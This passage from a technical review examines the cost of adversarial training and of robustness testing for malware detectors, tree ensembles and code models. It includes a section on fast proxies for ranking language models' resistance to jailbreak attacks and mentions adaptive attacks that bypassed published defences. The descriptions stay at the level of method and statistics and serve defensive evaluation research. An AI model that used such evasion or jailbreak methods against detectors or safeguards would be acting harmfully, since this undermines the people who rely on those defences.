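Lucas and colleagues trained 375 GreedyBlock detectors, one for each combination of five budgets, five dropout rates for the input, five dropout rates for the later layers, and one to three epochs. They attacked all of them and reported the most robust one. They apparently used the same 100 malicious files to choose this detector and to compare it with the older detectors.

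This probably makes the 0.83 too high. If a detector withstands an attack on 80% of all suitable files, its result on a random sample of 100 has a standard error of four percentage points. When many detectors are similarly robust, the one with the highest score has usually benefited from luck in the sample. The older results also came from choosing the best detector, but from far fewer candidates. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the 16-point gap, but the real difference could be several points smaller.

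A second sample would have made the comparison fairer. The test data contained 8,576 malicious files suitable for attack. At the average times above, running the seven attacks against the winning detector on 100 new files would take about 238,000 seconds, or less than three days.

The training time in the table also leaves out the search for good settings, so the 0.93 million seconds apply only to a developer who already knows which settings to use. By the same calculation, attacking all 375 detectors once takes about 89 million seconds, six times as much computation as generating the files for training on all three attacks. In practice, the team's tests took several months. The training times for the older methods also exclude testing, but those methods involved fewer detectors. To reduce the number of detectors that need a full test, the team also developed predictors of robustness that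 take little computation.

The method also worked on AvastNet, a network that reads only the first 512 kilobytes of a file. The best GreedyBlock detector had a true positive rate of 0.96 and a robustness of 0.88 in the results table but 0.71 in the text. The most robust adversarially trained version had a robustness of 0.01, but the team had not trained AvastNet on appended bytes, the attack that defeated it. The experiment therefore supports GreedyBlock-training on a second network but does not show that it beats training on all three attacks there. GreedyBlock-training took 3.2 million seconds, compared with 6.1 million for displacement training, a smaller saving than on the first network.

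The choice of model can matter as much as the training. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, ranks boosted trees that use extracted features first for robustness, just ahead of a network that reads only 100 kilobytes of each file. Most of the other networks that read raw bytes did poorly.

### When invalid examples help

In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested in three areas whether unrealistic examples, which take less compute to generate, can replace realistic ones.

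For text, the low-compute attack misspells words, while the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces them with synonyms. For botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, the low-compute attack applies projected gradient descent to measurements of network traffic. The realistic one keeps related measurements, such as packet and byte counts, consistent with each other. For malware, the low-compute attack changes a list of features, while the realistic one alters Windows files and runs them in an isolated machine to check that they still work.

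Generating a realistic example took 0.7 seconds for text, compared with 0.15 seconds for an unrealistic one. For botnets, the times were 0.95 and 0.12 seconds. For malware, they were 45.3 and 0.002 seconds, so a realistic example took 22,650 times as long.

The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack, in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
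|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

Training on unrealistic examples worked as well as training on realistic ones for botnets, helped a little with text and did almost nothing for malware. The perfect botnet scores were measured only on malicious traffic, so a detector that flagged nearly everything would also get 100%. Training on unrealistic examples hardly changed how well the detectors ranked malicious traffic above normal traffic, but that measure doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging traffic, so it can't rule out that they flagged too much.

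Using more unrealistic examples didn't make them as effective as realistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained for 20 epochs instead of 5 for text, and on 6,000 altered examples instead of 1,500 for malware, but neither change clearly improved the results. Generating 1,500 realistic malware examples takes about 19 hours at the average speed. Training on them raised accuracy under attack by 19 percentage points and slightly raised accuracy on unaltered files, from 90.6% to 91.2%.

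The malware detector was a random forest, so the researchers computed the gradient-based examples on a neural network with similar accuracy. Those examples might have missed weaknesses specific to the forest. But training on examples from a genetic search, which needs no gradients, didn't help either, even when all the examples satisfied the known rules for valid feature lists. Lists that satisfy those rules may still not correspond to any working program.

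To explain the results, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction in which each attack moves an input, the features it changes and how far it goes. They call the last of these *aggressiveness* and define it as

$$\frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x_{\text{nn}})}$$

Here D is the distance between two inputs, x is the original and x̂ is the altered version. x<sub>nn</sub> is the nearest unaltered example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. A value of 0.5 means the attack moved the input by half the distance between x and x<sub>nn</sub>.

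Cosine similarity compares the directions of two changes, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between unrealistic and realistic changes was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. The realistic malware attack also had an average aggressiveness of 42, compared with about 0.02 for the unrealistic ones. On the botnet data, the realistic and unrealistic attacks both changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from a port that botnets often use.

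This explanation fits the malware result well but doesn't fit all the others. The unrealistic text attack, which used misspellings, and the realistic one, which used synonyms, had similar directions and aggressiveness, yet training on misspellings gave much less protection. The synonym examples were spread more widely, so the misspellings may have missed many of the model's weaknesses. For two of the botnet datasets, the realistic attack was about four times as aggressive as the unrealistic one, but training on the unrealistic examples still gave full protection. In *From Testing to Defenses* (2025), Dyrmishi also cautions that the results may not apply to other systems, because each area was tested with only one model architecture, one training method and one set of features.

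GreedyBlock-training's success with invalid malware examples is compatible with these results. Its altered blocks resemble the runs of misleading bytes that displacement and appending produce, and the detector takes those bytes directly as input. The examples generated with little computation for the random forest changed feature lists in ways that had little in common with the real attack. An invalid example can therefore be useful if it exposes the same weakness as a working one.

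### Learning which feasible changes to make

A developer who can't find a good imitation can limit the search to changes that a real program could make. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used reinforcement learning for this search. A software agent tries sequences of edits and learns from the detector's scores which ones work. Their training on feasible edits to behaviour reports had reduced attack success to 0%.

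At each step, the agent chooses the kind of edit, the part of the report and the type of new text. It can add entries and rename items such as files, but it can't delete anything or replace the system functions the program calls. If it renames a file, the new name appears everywhere in the report. The detector then trains on the original and altered reports, and the process repeats for 15 rounds.

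Each round starts with a new agent. Agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained detector, while new ones could still find other ways to fool it.

The researchers also prove a simple relationship between the agent's reward and robustness. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for fooling the detector and 0 otherwise, its expected reward equals its probability of success. For the best possible agent,

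$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1-p$$

where p is the probability that the detector withstands the attack. A trained agent may do worse than the best possible one, so the measured p is only an upper bound.

The method also worked on a detector that distinguishes between malware families. The success rate of attacks making up to 1,000 edits fell from 100% to 0%, while gradient-based training left it at 99.5%. The data included only three malware families, which ran without a network connection, so a detector for a wider range of malware might be harder to protect.

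*REPLICANT* later tested reinforcement learning on Android malware. The attacker had full access to the detector and could add pieces of code taken from harmless apps. Training on REPLICANT's examples reduced the success of both its own attack and an earlier one to below 17%. Training on the earlier attack left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. Both attacks used the same set of possible changes, so the difference comes from how well each attack selected from them.

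The protection weakened as the attacker was able to make more changes that the developer had not used in training. Updating the detector on new malware restored accuracy on current samples but reduced robustness. A version of the update designed to preserve robustness avoided this loss.

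## Measuring robustness when the test is also expensive

A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable on an input, but a failed one may only mean that the search was too weak. Testing with a weak attack therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. Stronger attacks take more computation, so a developer who trained with a weak attack to save time will be tempted to test with one too.

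*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" because the developer has to show that no attack works. Ordinary accuracy is much easier to measure, since a few hundred random inputs give a good estimate. But random tests usually miss rare failures, which an attacker can search for deliberately. If a system fails on one variation in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

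### One hundred inputs, three tests

Suppose a model classifies 100 unaltered inputs correctly. A weak attack fools it on 10 of them and a strong attack on 40. Exact verification, which proves for each input whether any allowed alteration changes the prediction, shows that the model can be fooled on 45.

| Test | Inputs broken | Apparent robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | 10 | 90% |
| Strong attack | 40 | 60% |
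| Exact verification | 45 | 55% |

If a strong attack succeeds on 40 inputs and a weak attack succeeds on 10, including two where the strong attack failed, together they break 42 inputs. Running several attacks can therefore be worthwhile even when one is much stronger than the others.

Now suppose the developer trains the model on the weak attack. Afterwards the weak attack breaks only 2 inputs, but verification shows that 43 are still breakable. Robust accuracy measured with the weak attack has risen from 90% to 98%, while true robust accuracy has risen only from 55% to 57%.

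A weak attack can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose it breaks 10 of the 45 breakable inputs on one model and 15 of the 30 on another. The first model looks more robust because the attack broke fewer of its inputs, but it has 15 more breakable inputs than the second.

Even the 55% is exact only for these 100 inputs. If they are a random sample, it has a standard error of about five percentage points as an estimate for the population they were drawn from.

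Developers can check whether an attack is too weak without knowing how robust the model is. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes modifying the defended model so that it is guaranteed to have adversarial examples, then running the same attack on it. If the attack finds none, its failure on the original model is not good evidence of robustness. Passing this check doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough, because the added examples may be easier to find than the real ones. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a public ranking of attack programs by how well they reveal a model's worst cases.

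Carlini and colleagues also insist on *adaptive* attacks, which the tester designs for the specific defence. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), such attacks bypassed more than 50 defences published at leading machine-learning conferences. The paper predicts that outside researchers will expose fewer flawed defences for large language models, because few of them can afford the computation.

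### Malware defences under a better attack

*PAD* combines an Android malware detector with an *adversary detector*, a second network that flags apps unlike those in the training data. Its strongest version, PAD-SMA, trains both networks on a mixture of attacks. On the Malscan collection of apps, the paper reports an accuracy of at least 83.45% under 27 attacks. The one exception it reports is an attack that imitates several harmless apps and keeps whichever imitation works.

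Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested PAD-SMA and seven other detectors on Malscan with σ-binary, an attack designed for features that are either 0 or 1. The table shows the attack's success rate (%) when it could change up to 10 features, up to 50, or any number. The last column gives the median number changed in successful attacks.

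| Detector | Up to 10 | Up to 50 | No limit | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Four with an adversary detector but no adversarial training | 91.20 to 97.45 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| Trained with randomised rounding | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 10 |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 13 |

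PAD-SMA therefore withstood about 5% of unlimited attacks instead of at least 83%. Randomised rounding, Al-Dujaili and colleagues' method, had kept evasion to 35% or less in their tests on Windows malware, but almost every attack succeeded against it here. Adversarial training still made attacks harder. With up to 10 changes, σ-binary fooled AT-MaxMA about a quarter as often as the undefended network. The best defence depends on the limit, since AT-MaxMA did better than PAD-SMA at 10 and 50 changes and slightly worse with no limit.

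Much of PAD-SMA's apparent robustness disappeared even without the new attack. Three versions of projected gradient descent succeeded on 69% to 80% of malware when Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave them 10,000 steps and tuned them to each defence. Small details of an attack also made a large difference. Another existing attack searches among fractional feature values and then rounds the results to 0 or 1. Its success rate against PAD-SMA rose from 8.25% with an older rounding method to 36.82% with a better one.

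Testing only part of the defence overstated its robustness even more. When σ-binary targeted only the malware detector, PAD-SMA's adversary detector caught most of the altered apps, and the attack's success rate was 3.32%. The rate rose to 94.56% when σ-binary targeted both networks.

These attacks change lists of features rather than apps, and some of the changed lists may not match any working app. The 94.56% could therefore be higher than a real attacker would achieve. However, *PAD* also tested its defence mainly by searching over features, so this doesn't explain the gap between the two evaluations.

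### Exact verification of trees

Developers can avoid this uncertainty with tree ensembles of moderate size. The solver that finds the closest adversarial example can also do the simpler check of whether any change within a fixed limit alters the prediction. If it proves that none does, no future attack within that limit can succeed on that input. Exact results are especially useful for trees because attacks that rely on estimated gradients can make trees look far more robust than they are.

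In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach and colleagues measured how long such proofs take. They varied the depth of random forests from 3 to 9 and the number of trees from 5 to 125, and verification time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both. In a separate comparison of eight training methods, verifying a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and on each dataset the slowest model to verify took about 100 times as long as the fastest.

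The models that trained fastest were often slow to verify. Forests trained with GROOT or the four-case method took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Robust Boost was about 10 times faster to verify than to train, and TREANT up to 1,000 times faster.

This matters most when a developer searches for good settings, such as the depth, the number of trees and the perturbation size used in training. Each combination produces a new model, and the developer can't tell how robust it is without testing it. If the ratios above hold on CIS Fraud, trying 100 settings there would take:

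| Method | Training | Verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROOT | 4 minutes | 42 minutes to 7 hours | 46 minutes to 7 hours |
| Robust Boost | 78 hours | 8 hours | 86 hours |

GROOT is still much faster, but its advantage falls from more than 1,100 times to between 12 and 112 times. Verification takes at least 90% of GROOT's total time, so faster training would hardly help.

Gerlach and colleagues don't know how much of the difference in verification time comes from the training methods, because each method also had its own depth and number of trees. To save time, they verified only a small sample of inputs during the search for settings. They suggest stopping verification early for settings that are clearly doing worse than others, or using approximate verification. In their preliminary tests, however, the leaf-tuple attack gave inconsistent results as a substitute for the solver.

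Another option is to train an ensemble that is easy to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) does this for forests that decide by majority vote. If the attacker can change each feature by up to k, the method requires any two trees that test the same feature to use thresholds more than 2k apart. Suppose k is 0.1 and two trees test a feature at 0.3 and 0.6. No value lies within 0.1 of both thresholds, so the attacker can use that feature against only one of the trees.

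The attacks on different trees then don't interfere with each other. The verifier can test each tree separately and count how many the attacker can fool, instead of searching the huge number of leaf combinations in an ordinary ensemble. Verification time grows only slightly faster than the size of the forest. But the restriction on thresholds may lower accuracy, especially when the attacker can make large changes. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosting.

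### Predicting robustness from quicker measurements

No exact method of this kind is practical for large neural networks, so developers have to attack them. In the 2023 study of malware detectors that read raw bytes, testing took an average of about 1.5 million seconds per detector, or 17 days of computation. Lucas and colleagues therefore looked for *robustness proxies*, quick measurements that predict how a detector will do under the slow attacks. They used three kinds:

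- **Influence of individual bytes.** These measurements describe how strongly the detector's output depends on each byte, how much this varies between neighbouring bytes, and how quickly the answer changes when the most influential bytes are removed.
- **A fast attack.** This is the success rate of the appending attack, which takes far less time than displacement or replacement.
- **Performance on ordinary files.** This includes the share of malware detected and the threshold that gives a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless files.

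A selection procedure adds the most useful measurements one at a time, and a linear formula combines them. Fitting the formula requires detectors whose robustness is already known, so the developer must still run the slow attacks on some detectors.

They tried this on the 375 detectors from GreedyBlock-training. In one experiment, they attacked 81 detectors and predicted the robustness of the other 294. The correlation between predicted and measured robustness was 0.92. In another, they first discarded every detector that caught less than 80% of ordinary malware, which left 246. They attacked 49 of these and predicted the robustness of the other 197, and the correlation was 0.91.

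Attacking only the 10% of detectors with the best predicted robustness almost always found the most robust one. Including the detectors used to fit the formula, this meant attacking 110 or 69 detectors instead of 375. Lucas and colleagues estimate that this reduces total computation by about 50% to 80%. A developer who stops there may miss a better detector, but will have tested every one that looked promising against the real attacks.

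### When a proxy stops predicting

The same experiments show that a proxy that is good at rejecting poor models can still be useless for comparing good ones. In a third experiment, predictions determined which detectors to keep training. The correlation between predicted and measured robustness was 0.86 among the 98 detectors after one epoch, 0.64 among the 28 kept for a second, and 0.06 among the 12 kept for a third. Those 12 were all fairly robust, so the proxy no longer distinguished them. The filtering still reduced training time by about 40%.

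The correlations of 0.91 and 0.92 also somewhat overstate how well the proxies predict robustness, because the appending attack is both one of the proxies and one of the attacks used to measure robustness. Measured robustness depends only on the most successful attack, so when that is the appending attack, the formula's inputs already include the result that determines measured robustness. When the researchers predicted only the success of the slow attacks in the second experiment, the correlations were 0.81 for replacement and 0.79 for displacement.

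The relationship could disappear if the training method changed. The formula was fitted only to GreedyBlock detectors, which tend to resist all three attacks or none. Detectors trained on appended bytes resist that attack much better than displacement. On AvastNet, a detector trained on displacement resisted that attack well but failed on 87% to 99% of files with appended bytes. A developer who trains on the fast attack and then uses it as a proxy is therefore likely to overestimate robustness. Fitting a new formula on AvastNet gave a correlation of 0.83, so the approach can work on another network if the developer first runs the slow attacks on some of its detectors.

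For language models, an even simpler proxy gives a good ranking. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran six jailbreak attacks on 33 open models, using 300 harmful requests and 727 attempts per request. The attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one graphics card, or about six days per model. Asking the harmful question directly took one second, and attacking the embeddings took about five.

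Across six model families, the ranking by direct questions had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by the full set of attacks. But direct questions usually succeeded less than 5% of the time, even on models that the full set fooled far more often, so they are useful for ranking models by robustness but not for estimating how robust each one is.

This proxy also needs enough requests. If a model answers 2% of harmful requests when asked directly, there is a 36% chance that it will answer none of 50 and look the same as a model that never answers them. With 300 requests, the chance is about 0.2%. Beyer and colleagues found that embedding attacks gave better rankings than direct requests when there were fewer than 50 requests. As models become more robust, direct requests will succeed less often and developers will need more of them.

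### Certifying code models by vote

Another approach is to change how the model makes predictions so that the developer can calculate a guarantee of robustness. In *randomised smoothing*, the model classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common answer. For images, the alterations are random noise. *Position* (2025) gives the formula that uses the counts of each answer to calculate a distance within which the final answer can't change. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) adapts the method to the discrete features of malware.

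Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, apply the idea to source code. Their method, EnBecome, requires no training and no access to the model's weights. It makes 100 copies of each program, picks 90% of the identifiers in each copy at random, and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them. Every occurrence of a name changes in the same way, so the program should still work. The model classifies each copy, and EnBecome takes the majority vote as the prediction.

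Suppose a program has ten identifiers, and each copy changes nine and keeps one. If an attacker has renamed three of the ten, there is a 30% chance that the kept name is one of those three. The other 70% of copies contain none of the attacker's names. If the correct answer had a large enough majority before the attack, it should still win.

The *certified radius* is the largest number of renamed identifiers for which the calculation guarantees this. Let h be the number of identifiers, k the number kept and r the number the attacker renames. The chance that a copy keeps at least one of the attacker's names is

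$$\beta = 1-\binom{h-r}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

The votes give only an estimate of the correct answer's true share, so the method calculates a cautious lower limit *L* and upper limit *U* for it. It certifies r changes if

$$L-\beta U>\tfrac12$$

With *L* = 0.80 and *U* = 0.95, three changes give 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.515, which is enough. Four changes give 0.42, which is too low, so the certified radius is 3.

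One of two gaps in the published proof is that it multiplies β by *U*, which assumes that the copies keeping an attacker's name were no more likely than the others to have voted correctly. If all of those copies had voted correctly, three changes could lower the share of correct votes to 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, which is not a majority. Subtracting β alone would be safe but would certify only two changes.

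The proof also treats a changed name as completely hidden, but EnBecome edits characters, which can leave part of the attacker's name visible to the model. The reported radii are therefore better read as estimates than as guarantees. Replacing the names with a fixed placeholder would hide them completely, but that would be a different method with different results.

Han and colleagues report an average radius of 1.63 for detecting defects, in programs with an average of 6.55 identifiers. For detecting duplicated code, the average radius is 2.39, in programs with an average of 8.20 identifiers. Some programs may have a radius of zero, so an average of 1.63 doesn't mean that every program can withstand one change. The radius also covers only renaming, not changes to a program's structure.

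In tests with three attacks, EnBecome lowered the average attack success rate against a CodeBERT defect detector from 42.43% to 9.74%. Accuracy on unaltered code hardly changed, going from 61.86% to 62.15%. Using 1,000 copies instead of 100 gave no further improvement. The success rate is the share of a set of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies. If the attacks created that set using the undefended model, an attack that queried the voting model directly could succeed more often.

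EnBecome also lowered ALERT's success rate on two larger code models, from 86.54% to 30.04% for StarCoder and from 68.74% to 28.65% for CodeLlama. But both models were right on only about half of the unaltered programs, roughly what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question.

EnBecome moves computation from training to use. For defect detection, RoPGen, a defence that retrains the model, took 141,010 seconds to prepare and then 0.010 seconds per program. SPACE took 2,240 seconds to prepare and then 0.015 seconds per program. EnBecome took 0.724 seconds per program, plus 1,328 seconds to make the altered copies for 1,000 test programs. Every new program needs its own copies, so the total is about 2 seconds per program. EnBecome therefore uses more total computation than SPACE after about 1,100 programs and more than RoPGen after about 69,000. It suits a developer who checks a modest number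 of programs or can't retrain the model.

Voting also makes the model slower to test. With EnBecome, each query to a duplicate-code detector takes at least 1.5 seconds. ALERT's 2,000 or more queries would therefore take over 50 minutes per program, compared with about half a minute on a model defended by SPACE.
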